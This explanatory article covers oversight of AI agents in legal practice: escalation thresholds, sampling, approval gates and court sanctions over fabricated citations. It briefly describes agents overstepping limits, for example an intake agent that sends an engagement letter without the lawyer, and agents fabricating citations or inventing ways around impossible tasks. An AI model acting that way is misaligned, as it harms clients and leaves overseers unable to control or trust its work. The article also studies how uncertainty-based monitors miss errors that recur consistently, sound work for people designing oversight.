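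Users rejected 39% of the plans that the same agent presented before starting work. They may read plans more carefully than single requests, or plans may need changing more often. Either way, a lawyer who corrects a plan can prevent mistakes that would take a lot of work to fix later, such as a motion built on the wrong state's law. But the agent may not carry out the plan well. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plan to search for contrary authority, for example, doesn't show whether the agent searched well.

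An escalation system refers only selected cases to a lawyer. LawFairy, an immigration firm that the SRA authorised in February 2026, selects them by the type of legal question. Its software applies rules with objective criteria and flags evaluative questions, such as whether an applicant is credible, for human input. A lawyer can inspect this method of selection in advance. However, Sönke Lund of the International Bar Association told Thomas that such a system may miss a case that falls under an exception. Other systems escalate when the agent's answers seem uncertain, an approach that researchers at Google tested on privilege review.

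### An escalation system for privilege review

Before a party to a lawsuit hands over its documents, its lawyers must find and withhold the privileged ones. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves documents, classifies each one and lists those withheld. Because each step depends on earlier ones, a mistake can spread, which Sinha and colleagues call "trajectory collapse". For example, an agent that mistakes a company's in-house lawyer for a sales manager may treat her emails as ordinary business messages and mark them for release.

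A low error rate adds up over several steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and never recovers from an error, gets all of eight steps right only about 85% of the time. In the tests without human review, the agent took 7.8 steps on average and made its first error at step 3.2 on average, so four or five later steps could build on that error. The average position of the first error shows where errors begin, but not how many other documents they affect.

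The system has four checks. Before work starts, a small classifier estimates the probability that the agent can complete the task with its tools and permissions. If the estimate is below 0.70, the task goes to an attorney. This check is meant to stop impossible requests, such as one for sealed records that the agent has no permission to open, because an agent may invent a way to carry them out. Sinha and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,400 examples.

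During the work, a checkpoint estimates whether each step makes a good result more likely. The software runs the task forward 20 times from the current point to get an average score, V. It then compares V with the expected score after the proposed step, R:

A = R − V

If A is below 0.05, the software discards the step and the agent tries again. Sinha and colleagues report that these checkpoints intercepted an error in 71% of runs on average, but do not explain how the software calculates the scores. In a real case, nobody knows in advance which documents are privileged, so it is unclear how the software could tell a good result from a bad one.

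Before the agent changes a record or sends a document, the system runs the action in a test environment and checks it against a list of forbidden actions. These include sending a document marked "Attorney Eyes Only" to someone who isn't a lawyer, and altering the list of withheld documents after the deadline. This check doesn't depend on how certain the agent is, but it can only stop actions that someone thought to forbid. It also can't protect a privileged email that the agent has labelled as ordinary.

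The last check measures how much the agent's answers vary. The agent classifies each document ten times, and the software calculates the entropy of the ten labels, a measure of how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the ten answers that gave a particular label, and the sum runs over all the labels. With two possible labels and logarithms to base 2, ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. A split of nine to one gives 0.47, eight to two gives 0.72, and five to five gives 1. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, the agent stops and an attorney decides. With a threshold of 0.3, a document would go to an attorney if even one of the ten answers differed.

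Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 would escalate the same documents on this scale, since no split of ten answers gives a value between them. Sinha and colleagues got different results at those two thresholds, so they probably used more than two labels or another scale. They intend the measure to capture the model's lack of knowledge, but an ambiguous document can produce the same spread of answers. The distinction matters little for deciding when to call a lawyer, because lack of knowledge and ambiguity are both good reasons to call one.

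When a document is escalated, the attorney sees it along with the agent's reasoning, the reason for the escalation, and suggested labels with confidence levels. Sinha and colleagues say this design preserves the attorney's judgment. It is more likely to do so if the attorney records a view before seeing the suggested labels.

### What each threshold achieves

Sinha and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 synthetic documents, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Two attorneys had decided which documents were privileged. The table applies the results to a case with 10,000 documents, 1,000 of them privileged. The last column shows the number of additional reviews for each additional release prevented, compared with the row above.

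| Arrangement | Share of privileged documents released | Share of documents an attorney reviews | Privileged documents released | Attorney reviews | Extra reviews per release prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human | 8.3% | 0% | 83 | 0 | – |
| Threshold 0.7 | 5.1% | 12.4% | 51 | 1,240 | 39 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 3.2% | 23.7% | 32 | 2,370 | 59 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.7% | 47.9% | 17 | 4,790 | 161 |
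| Attorney reviews everything | 0.4% | 100% | 4 | 10,000 | 401 |

Each further step towards full review costs more per release prevented. If a review costs $2, the firm spends about $80 for each release it prevents by introducing the 0.7 threshold, and about $800 for each additional release it prevents by moving from the 0.3 threshold to full review. Full review may still be worth its $20,000 cost, because releasing a single email in which the client admits the weakness of its case could cost much more.

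The agent's uncertainty is a useful guide to which documents need review. If attorneys reviewed a random 23.7% of the documents and were as accurate as in the full review, about 64 privileged documents would still go out. With the 0.5 threshold, 32 went out. Some of that difference may come from the other three checks, because Sinha and colleagues did not test the checks separately.

The paper describes the result too favorably when it says the 0.5 threshold would save about 76% of attorney hours "at comparable PWR", meaning a comparable share of privileged documents released. But 3.2% is eight times 0.4%. In the example, 32 of the client's privileged documents would go to the other side instead of four. The 95% confidence intervals, 2.5% to 3.9% and 0.1% to 0.8%, don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The saving in hours also assumes that escalated documents take no longer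 to review than average, although they are likely to be harder.

The figures are also inconsistent. Sinha and colleagues report a recall of 0.74 for the agent without human review. If recall has its usual meaning, the share of privileged documents that were identified, the agent missed 26% of them, not 8.3%. Likewise, the recall of 0.96 for full attorney review would mean that attorneys missed 4%, not 0.4%. The paper does not explain how the measures relate.

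Sinha and colleagues call the study preliminary. They did not measure how often the two attorneys agreed on which documents were privileged, and synthetic documents may lack the jargon, attachments and tangled email chains of a real case. A newer model would probably release fewer documents at every threshold. The pattern of rising costs is more likely to hold than any of the percentages, because a sensible system escalates the most doubtful documents first.

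### Errors that never reach a lawyer

If the agent gives a document the same wrong label ten times, the entropy of its labels is zero, so no positive threshold will send the document to an attorney. At the strictest threshold, attorneys reviewed almost half of the documents, and 17 privileged ones were still sent out. When attorneys reviewed every document, they missed four privileged ones. If they missed no more than four among the escalated documents, at least 13 of the 17 were never escalated.

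Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this kind. They asked models trivia and science questions and picked out the wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. They also tested how well a measure based on the spread of answers separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For one model on science questions, the measure scored 0.88 on errors that varied between attempts but only 0.46 on repeated errors. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors.

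Reasoning models may increase the share of errors that escape a check based on comparing a model's answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two open-weight models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. On a hard science test with four options per question, the probability that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 0.61 to 0.74 with reasoning on. This probability rose in all ten comparisons. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so a firm would still be better off using it, but disagreement between answers would be less likely to reveal the remaining errors.

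Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no privilege question always match, so Althoubi's result applies more directly to open questions, such as which case governs a dispute. Althoubi also found that, in the smaller model, a high probability for the chosen answer indicated a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on. A threshold that works for one model may therefore fail after an update. Sinha and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold monthly against attorney-labelled documents. They recommend starting at 0.4 but did not test that value.

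### Random samples and planted errors

To find out what the agent missed, a lawyer has to review some documents that it did not escalate. In the example with the 0.5 threshold, the agent would decide 7,630 documents by itself. If all 32 released documents are among them, a random sample of 300 would contain about one of the 32 on average and would have a 28% chance of containing none. The lawyer would need to sample about 700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

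Sampling is therefore a poor way to remove rare errors one by one, but it lets the firm estimate how many there are. Finding one error can also lead to others. If the sample includes an email from the in-house lawyer whom the agent mistook for a sales manager, the firm can search for all her other emails. Sampling only the documents marked for release would make better use of the reviewer's time, because those contain the harmful errors. The firm has to review the sample before the release, though, or it will only learn how much has already gone out.

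A firm can measure the agent's errors by checking a sample of its work, and can plant errors to measure how many the reviewer catches. It also needs to count how often the reviewer makes correct passages worse, because a reviewer who objects to everything would score well on planted errors alone. New York guidance recommends that legal aid organisations measure the share of AI outputs that staff accept on first review. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a high share may mean the tool is reliable or the reviewer is lenient.

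Planting only a few errors gives a rough estimate of how many a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The test also has to include misdescribed cases and omissions as well as invented cases. The firm must keep a list of what it planted and remove everything before filing, or it could send an invented case to court.

When a reviewer misses planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a move to other work or retraining. A firm could also change the work, for example by sending the reviewer fewer documents. If several reviewers miss the same kind of error, the problem is probably the task, and more training is unlikely to fix it.

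### Approval gates and reversible actions

A firm can let an agent do reversible work without interruption and require a lawyer's approval for steps that are hard or impossible to undo. A lawyer can discard a poor first draft before it harms anyone, but may not be able to take back a filed motion, an accepted settlement or documents sent to an opponent. Requiring approval only for such steps keeps the requests few enough for lawyers to read.

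*From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article in the National Law Review by the legal software company Filevine, proposes three levels of human oversight. Agents may handle intake, scheduling and filing of documents within the firm on their own. They may also draft research memos and demand letters, but a lawyer must verify each draft. Only humans may conduct final settlement negotiations, appear in court or decide on a strategy that could end the case. No email goes to a client, an opponent or a court without a human "release click".

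The release click is useful because it doesn't rely on the agent to judge whether it needs help. But a lawyer can click without reading, as most of Anthropic's testers apparently did. The scheme also understates the risk of intake, which Filevine considers low because intake involves no legal judgment. If an agent files a prospective client's message in the wrong folder and nobody notices for a month, the deadline for bringing the claim may pass. The consequences of an error are therefore a more reliable guide to which steps need checking than a category such as "administrative".

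Firms can also make more actions reversible. An email system can hold outgoing messages for an hour, and an agent can work on copies of documents instead of the originals. In the system by Sinha and colleagues, the database can undo a change that fails a check. For actions outside the firm's own systems, such as uploading a file, the software sends a second command to reverse the first. That may delete the file, but an opponent may already have read it, so a person must approve such an upload beforehand, as well as any other transfer of client data.

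Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouped approvals, which let a lawyer compare related changes. A lawyer could review 30 contract edits side by side and notice that two conflict, which someone approving them one at a time might miss. The group has to be small enough to read. Few lawyers would examine every edit in a single request covering 400, even though it would interrupt them only once.

### When checking costs more than doing the work

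An agent saves time only if instructing it, checking its work and fixing its errors together take less time than doing the work by hand. Suppose a lawyer would need five hours to write a memo that cites 20 cases. Instructing the agent takes 15 minutes and checking each case takes ten, for a total of three hours and 35 minutes, which saves the lawyer almost an hour and a half. But if the lawyer also spends two hours repeating the research to look for omitted cases, the total is 35 minutes longer than writing the memo by hand.

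Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Yuvaraj's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) calls this a hypothesis and gives a reason for it: the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument lacks new empirical evidence, and that lawyers adopt AI to save time on particular parts of a file, not on everything.

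Slaw's objection is persuasive for tasks where confirming an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding one clause in a thousand pages may take hours, but checking it takes a minute once the lawyer has the page. In the Los Angeles debt experiment, where each recommendation came with highlighted passages, students worked faster and more accurately even though they checked the AI's answers. Yuvaraj's argument is stronger for judgments about strategy and for omissions, where checking means repeating much of the research.

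Links to sources move more tasks into the first group. Filevine advises lawyers to check each of the agent's claims against the linked source document and not to use an output that has no such link. *GANDR* (2026) describes a two-agent research system that attaches a source check to each claim as it writes the answer. On 185 test items, the system outperformed every other system that used the same underlying model. When the source is a court opinion, the lawyer still has to read enough of it to know whether the linked passage is the court's holding or an argument the court rejected.

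Lawyers may also skip checks that are worth making. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (2025) describes verification as the hardest and most important problem in legal AI. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues warn in the paper that a busy lawyer who turns to AI to save time "may not add back the time necessary" to evaluate its output carefully. They also believe checking often costs very little compared with the fees and fines errors can cause.

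*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that attorneys do check AI-generated briefs because sanctions make it more expensive not to. The hundreds of lawyers in Charlotin's database are evidence that the threat often fails. Skipping the check can be cheaper for an individual lawyer. Suppose checking takes two hours, worth $600. If 5% of unchecked briefs contain a false citation, half of those are discovered and the fine is $5,000, the expected fine is only $125. Harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation could make checking worthwhile, but a lawyer rushing to meet a deadline may not think about either. The expected penalty is even lower in contract work, where no judge reads the result.

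### AI systems that check other AI systems

Automated checking is cheap enough to run on every output. In Anthropic's experiment, an AI classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and the classifier's performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

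Adding a human check to the classifier would have achieved almost nothing. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them, about 5%. If people and software had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have refused about 16. The commands the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise. A firm therefore can't assume that a human reviewer will catch what an automated checker overlooks, unless the human looks for something different, such as whether the client would want the action.

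Checking legal citations is harder than blocking an obviously dangerous command. In the test by Liu and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent found most of the planted errors but raised many false alarms. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its alarms were correct. A firm with an associate patient enough to check every alarm might prefer the GPT-5 agent, while a lawyer who would start ignoring alarms might do better with Claude Code.

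Performance also varied with the type of error. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a more capable model with the same access would have the same problem. Cases missing from a database also caused false alarms. Of 132 correct citations that the free database CourtListener could not match, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as false and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Two checkers from different companies can therefore make the same mistake when they search the same incomplete database.

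A checker may also make the same errors about the law as the model that wrote the draft, particularly if both are the same model. Using a model from a different developer helps. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which one model consistently repeated an error, and found that a second model, from another developer, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. They detected more of the repeated errors when they used a second model to help judge the first model's answers.

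The evidence comes from old models answering trivia and science questions. The checker's size also mattered, as a large model from the same family judged a small model's answers almost as well as a large model from another family did. The method reads the checker's internal calculations, which a law firm usually can't do with a commercial product. The firm could still ask a second company's model to review the draft, but the results might be weaker.

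Language models also tend to rate their own writing more highly than other text of the same quality. An agent that reviews its own motion may therefore approve it because it favours the style, as well as because it shares the draft's mistakes. Narrow questions reduce the bias towards its own style. Asking whether a sentence appears on page 12 of the opinion leaves less room for preference than asking whether an argument is persuasive, and ordinary search software can confirm the answer.

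## Who answers for errors

Some errors will get past both the lawyer and the software that checks the agent's work. When people then say the lawyer who made the final decision is accountable, they can mean four things. The lawyer may have to explain what happened, a professional regulator may discipline the lawyer, a court may impose a sanction such as a fine, or the client may claim compensation. An error can lead to one of these without the others.

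### Four kinds of accountability

A judge who finds a false citation usually asks for an explanation first, and the answer affects what the judge does next. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, in which a law firm filed two invented citations. The firm promptly admitted the mistake and voluntarily took steps to correct it, which satisfied the court.

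However, lawyers can't explain an error if they don't know how it happened. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals in the United Kingdom, questioned an adviser named Tahir Mohammed about an invented case in his grounds of appeal. Mohammed first denied using AI. After searching his browsing history, he still couldn't say where the case came from, and guessed that he had opened Google's "AI Mode" by accident. When the judges asked Google's AI about the invented case, it named different panels of judges depending on how they worded the question.

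Professional discipline is about who may practise, so a lawyer can face it even if nobody lost money or meant to deceive. In *12884 2026 Kumar* (2026), the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal for England and Wales first dealt with a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer, cited non-existent cases in his defence against his own regulator. The regulator did not allege dishonesty, but the tribunal struck him off. It counted the invented cases and false statements of law as misconduct, but not the typing errors in citations. Kumar also had a criminal conviction for employing someone without the right to work, and according to Legal Futures' *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, either ground would have been enough to strike him off.

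Court sanctions protect the court's proceedings. An American federal judge can sanction a lawyer under Rule 11 for carelessness alone. English judges can also make careless lawyers pay costs, but contempt of court, which can lead to prison, requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true.

Washington State Bar News' *Fessing Up* (2025) explains that Washington's malpractice standard requires the skill, care, diligence and knowledge of a reasonable lawyer. To be compensated, a client must prove that the lawyer fell short of this standard and that the failure caused a loss.

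### One false authority and one missed deadline

Suppose the motion to dismiss from the earlier example contains an invented case. An associate instructed the agent, a partner signed the motion, and a local lawyer also signed and filed it because the partner isn't a member of that court's bar. The judge can demand an explanation from both signers, fine them and report them to their regulators. But if the motion would have failed anyway, the client has lost little beyond the fees.

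Suppose an intake agent records the wrong date and the deadline for a client's claim passes. The client has lost the whole claim. There is no false filing for a judge to punish, so the main consequence is a negligence claim against the firm. An American client usually has to prove that the original claim would probably have succeeded, whereas English courts can award the value of a lost chance. If the claim was worth 200,000 and had a 40% chance of success, the client could receive about 80,000 in England and nothing under the usual American rule.

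The table shows who can bear each consequence.

| | Explanation | Discipline | Court sanction | Payment to the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate who used the agent | To the partner, and to the judge if asked | Yes | Mainly if the associate signed | Rarely in person |
| Partner who signed | To the judge | Yes | Yes | Usually through the firm |
| Local counsel | To the judge | Yes | Yes, though sometimes no fine | Possible |
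| Firm | Through its partners | Yes in England, rarely in the United States | Possible | Yes |
| Insurer | No | No | Usually doesn't cover fines | If the policy covers the error |
| Vendor | Only if its contract requires one | No | No | Only if the firm or client can sue it successfully |

Clients can also suffer from a sanction aimed at their lawyer. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a case in which a magistrate judge fined the plaintiffs' lawyer $250 and referred him to the court's conduct committee. The judge also struck out the motions to approve a settlement, without permission to refile them, and found the lawyer inadequate to represent the class. The delay probably mattered far more than the fine to the people waiting for that settlement.

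### How American courts divide the blame

Supervisors who did not use AI themselves have had little success in shifting responsibility to those who did. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc* (2026), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania considered a motion with at least eight defective citations. A newly graduated law clerk at a New York firm had researched it with two AI tools from LexisNexis. Her supervisor, Yen-Yi Anderson, asked her to double-check every citation, accepted her assurance that she had, and signed the motion. Jeffrey Goldin, the local counsel in Pennsylvania, signed and filed it without reading the cases.

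Anderson argued that she hadn't known about the AI and could reasonably assume that a recent graduate knew not to use it recklessly. Judge Kearney answered that lawyers who sign a filing cannot delegate the duty to check it, however their firm divides the work. He ordered Anderson to pay a $4,000 fine from her own money. He called it "a misallocation of responsibility" that she had fired the clerk but had not corrected the motion, even after the opposing side reported a false quotation.

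Goldin paid nothing, although Judge Kearney wrote, "Local counsel is not a rubber stamp." Goldin had accepted responsibility and taken a course on AI. He had also arranged to receive future filings, along with every authority they cite, at least 48 hours before the deadline. This gives him time and information he lacked before, though he still has to use them. The judge ordered him to send the decision to a local lawyers' association as a lesson for others.

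Other federal courts have divided fines differently. Judge Kearney's decision describes the first two cases in the table. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) gives three of the fines in the Kansas case, and the fourth is the remainder of the $12,000 total given in Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

| Case | Person who used AI | Other lawyers |
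|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, Wyoming, 2025 | $3,000 and removal from the case | $1,000 each for two supervising lawyers |
| *N.Z. v. Fenix*, California, December 2025 | $3,000 | $10,000 for co-counsel who signed |
| *Lifetime Well*, Pennsylvania, January 2026 | No court sanction, but lost her job | $4,000 for the supervisor, no fine for local counsel |
| Patent case, Kansas, February 2026 | $5,000 and loss of admission to the court | $3,000 each for two lawyers, $1,000 for a fourth |

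In *Fenix*, the co-counsel paid over three times as much as the lawyer who had used ChatGPT without telling them. Their firm normally checked sections written by other firms, but skipped the check because it knew and trusted her. In Kansas, the lawyer who had used AI paid the most. The judge still held the others responsible, as The Law Reporters' *AI-generated 'Hallucinations' in Patent Case* (2026) notes.

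These amounts are a poor measure of each lawyer's share of the blame. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is needed to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same thing, so a lawyer who has already apologised and changed their practice may pay less than an equally careless one who hasn't. The rule also normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, but Judge Kearney sanctioned Anderson and not her firm.

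In a Delaware case reported in November 2026, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules but fined only two. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third was local counsel who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Local counsel can refuse to sign a brief they haven't had time to read, even though a late draft reduces their control over it, and courts rely on them to vouch for lawyers from elsewhere. If judges regularly excuse local counsel who apologise, those lawyers will have less reason to read the draft.

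Opposing lawyers may gain responsibilities too. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) considers whether the duties of diligence and competence require a lawyer to identify misstatements in an opponent's filing and tell the court. The proposed opinion also covers when a lawyer must report an opponent who has filed hallucinated material. Such a duty would formalise a check that already catches many errors, though the checking lawyer's client would have to pay for it. It also wouldn't help much if both sides were careless. Amir's *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (June 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI.

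### The English position since Ayinde

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a man seeking emergency housing. She denied using AI, and the court did not decide whether she had. Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed her, did not check barristers' citations. Another judge had already ordered Forey and the centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

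The High Court found that Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but didn't start them, partly because she was very junior and her supervisors might also have failed. It referred her to her regulator and asked the regulator to look into her supervision. It also referred Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge at the law centre, because he had done too little after the council warned him that the cases could not be found. It cleared Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal who had passed every problem to Amadigwe or Forey and followed their instructions.

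In the second case, a client suing two banking companies for £89.4 million had done his own legal research, partly with AI. His solicitor relied on that research without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The judges called it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for legal research and referred the solicitor to his regulator. They did not refer a barrister who had seen the documents and advised against the application, because he had not put them before the court.

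*Ayinde* requires lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, even if someone else did the research. It also requires managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and says courts will ask whether they have. The law firm CMS's commentary, *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, reads the judgment as creating a "non-delegable duty" to verify. English solicitors can probably still have a competent colleague do the checking, as long as they make sure it happens and answer for the result. Judge Kearney's reading of Rule 11 is stricter because the lawyer who signs must apply their own judgment.

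Later English decisions have put more weight on management. In October 2025, a Birmingham judge considered a document signed by the solicitor Raphael Newton that cited two fake cases. Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases* reports that the judge found administrative staff had added them. Law Gazette quotes him as calling this "in substance a failure of management at the firm". He did not refer Newton separately to the regulator, since it would learn of the costs order anyway.

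A month later, the Upper Tribunal was stricter with Zubair Rasheed, a solicitor whose brother had drafted grounds with several false citations. Rasheed had not checked them before they were filed. The judges wrote that a supervisor who misses a junior's false citations is likely to be "more culpable" than a lawyer who misses their own, because the supervisor has also failed to help the junior develop. They referred Rasheed to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). Rasheed was both the supervisor and his firm's compliance officer, so both decisions hold managers responsible. The decisions are harder to reconcile on what solicitors owe the court when they put their own name to a document.

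The Upper Tribunal has also changed its claim form for judicial review, the procedure for challenging a public body's decision. Lawyers must now confirm that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports the point they cite it for. The last requirement covers filings that misdescribe real cases, which Florida's rule may not cover.

Referrals continued in 2026. Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* (2026) reports that a judge referred two solicitors and their firm, AML Legal, to the SRA. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026) quotes one of the firm's appeal documents, which still contained the placeholder "pp [ref]" where page numbers should have been, an error anyone reading the sentence carefully would have noticed. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reports that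 Pinsent Masons and three of its solicitors were also referred, so the consequences extended beyond the junior associate who had used AI. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*.

In November 2026, Rose (2026) reported in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, had again cited a fictitious case. The court called this "unsatisfactory" but decided it had not affected the outcome.

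### Is an agent an assistant, a product or a service?

Lawyers disagree about which existing rules apply to an agent's mistakes. If the agent is like a nonlawyer assistant under Model Rule 5.3, the lawyer must supervise it. If it is a product, the lawyer must choose and use it competently, and the manufacturer may answer for defects. If it is part of a service, the lawyer must supervise the company that provides it.

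The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to "engage a person to become a client". The agent might divide this goal among several other agents, which collect information, draft an engagement letter and update the firm's records. If one of them sends the letter without consulting the lawyer, the recipient could reasonably believe that the lawyer now represents them. In Oregon, a client's reasonable belief determines whether a lawyer-client relationship exists, so the firm could owe duties to someone it doesn't know about.

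NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* explains that the opinion applies Rule 5.3 to vendors as outside service providers. Lawyers should find out how a vendor protects information and which other companies' software it uses. The article concludes from this that the lawyer supervises the provider and that the agent is not itself an "assistant".

This reading fits the passage on vendors, but the opinion also covers the agent's own behaviour. It recommends automatically notifying a responsible lawyer of any conversation that might create a client relationship, and having the lawyer or trained staff review it promptly. It also describes requiring a lawyer's approval for autonomous actions as "prudent", citing the duty to supervise under Rule 5.3. This advice on approval is weaker than California's ban on letting an AI system file court documents.

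Supervising the vendor and supervising the agent solve different problems. A lawyer who reads every intake conversation can catch the agent misjudging a caller, which the vendor's security policies wouldn't reveal, but won't learn that the vendor passes the conversations to a third company. The label matters little for professional discipline, because the lawyer remains responsible for the work under all three approaches. It matters more for compensation, because a claim over a defective product has different requirements from a claim over a poor service.

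Some risks fall outside the ethics rules. NWSidebar notes that the opinion does not address what happens if an agent quotes a particular fee or misleads consumers. If the agent offers to handle a divorce for $1,000 and the work costs $10,000, the firm may have to honour the price or dispute it in court.

### Vendors and insurers

Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026) describes the last report of an American Bar Association task force on AI. The task force asked whether the developer, the data provider or the lawyer who approved the work is at fault when AI causes an error. It expects courts to settle the question case by case.

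Whether a firm can make its vendor share the cost of an error depends first on their contract. Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy, make the customer responsible for checking the output, and limit what the vendor must pay, often to about a year's fees. If a firm pays $20,000 a year under such a limit and settles a client's claim for $500,000, it could recover at most $20,000 from the vendor. A large firm may be able to negotiate a higher limit. A firm also has a better argument that it was misled if the vendor advertised the product as free of hallucinations.

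The client usually has no contract with the vendor. American courts often reject negligence and product claims for purely financial losses, which are the usual result of bad legal work. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, expressly covers software, but it doesn't compensate for purely financial loss either. The vendor can also argue that the loss resulted from the lawyer's failure to check. A human final decision therefore helps protect the vendor, whether or not the lawyer could realistically have found the error.

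An article on Mondaq predicts that more responsibility will move to designers and deployers as agents become more autonomous. It compares agents with self-driving cars, for which the United Kingdom makes manufacturers increasingly responsible as the car takes over the driving. But Parliament made that change by legislation. The professional rules for lawyers currently take the opposite approach, since California's guidance requires more of the lawyer as the system becomes more autonomous. A law firm is also a deployer, so it could remain liable even if the article's prediction is correct.

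Malpractice insurance usually pays for negligent legal services, but not for fines. A firm needs to check whether its policy excludes claims that arise from AI, because a broad exclusion could defeat cover for an ordinary missed deadline if an agent kept the calendar. The firm should also tell the insurer the truth about human review, because a false statement could put its cover at risk. Most American states don't require lawyers to have malpractice insurance, so a client with a good claim against a small firm may never collect. In England, the SRA requires firms to have insurance and limits what insurers may exclude, which gives clients better protection.

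### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish compared the human in an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the human closest to the failure absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology and those behind it. Applied to legal agents, the argument has three premises:

1. When an agent makes an error, the lawyer who approved its work takes the blame.
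2. That lawyer had little control over the error.
3. Blaming the lawyer shields whoever designed the system.

If all three are true, the human final decision gives clients someone to blame but does little to prevent errors.

The sanctions cases strongly support the first premise. Every court described above directed its fines, costs orders and referrals at lawyers or their firms. In *Lifetime Well*, the clerk said she mainly used LexisNexis tools for research, but the judge blamed the lawyers' lack of diligence and expressly declined to condemn the technology.

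The second premise is false for most of these errors. Anderson could have looked up her eight citations in about an hour. Forey could have searched the National Archives' website for free. The premise is much more plausible for a case that the agent never retrieved, or for a reviewer with 300 approvals a day. Such errors rarely appear in sanctions decisions, so the reported cases are weak evidence of how often lawyers take the blame for errors they could not control.

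Support for the third premise is mixed. A fine against a lawyer doesn't prevent the firm from suing the vendor, and the contract might protect the vendor even if no judge had blamed anyone. But courts rarely investigate why a tool failed once they have found a lawyer who should have checked. In Charlotin's database, most American decisions about lawyers don't name the product, so other customers learn little about which tools to avoid.

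The firm may also be the designer. A managing partner who gives one associate 300 approvals a day has designed a system that is likely to fail. The English decisions offer some protection against shifting the blame to junior staff, because courts can ask whether managers met their own responsibilities. Those decisions do not expose the vendor to liability.

The usual reply is that lawyers choose the tool, profit from the time it saves, and can refuse to use it, unlike someone assigned to operate a machine. In exchange for the exclusive right to do certain legal work, they accept responsibility for how they do it. A client also shouldn't have to work out which of several software companies caused an error before anyone will answer for it.

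This is convincing for a partner who buys an agent, sets the workload and shares the firm's profits. It is less convincing for Haringey Law Centre, a charity with little money and many cases, which did not profit from the error. The High Court acknowledged the centre's difficulties but thought professional standards were arguably even more important in such a setting. That justifies protecting the centre's clients, but it doesn't show that the staff had time to do so.

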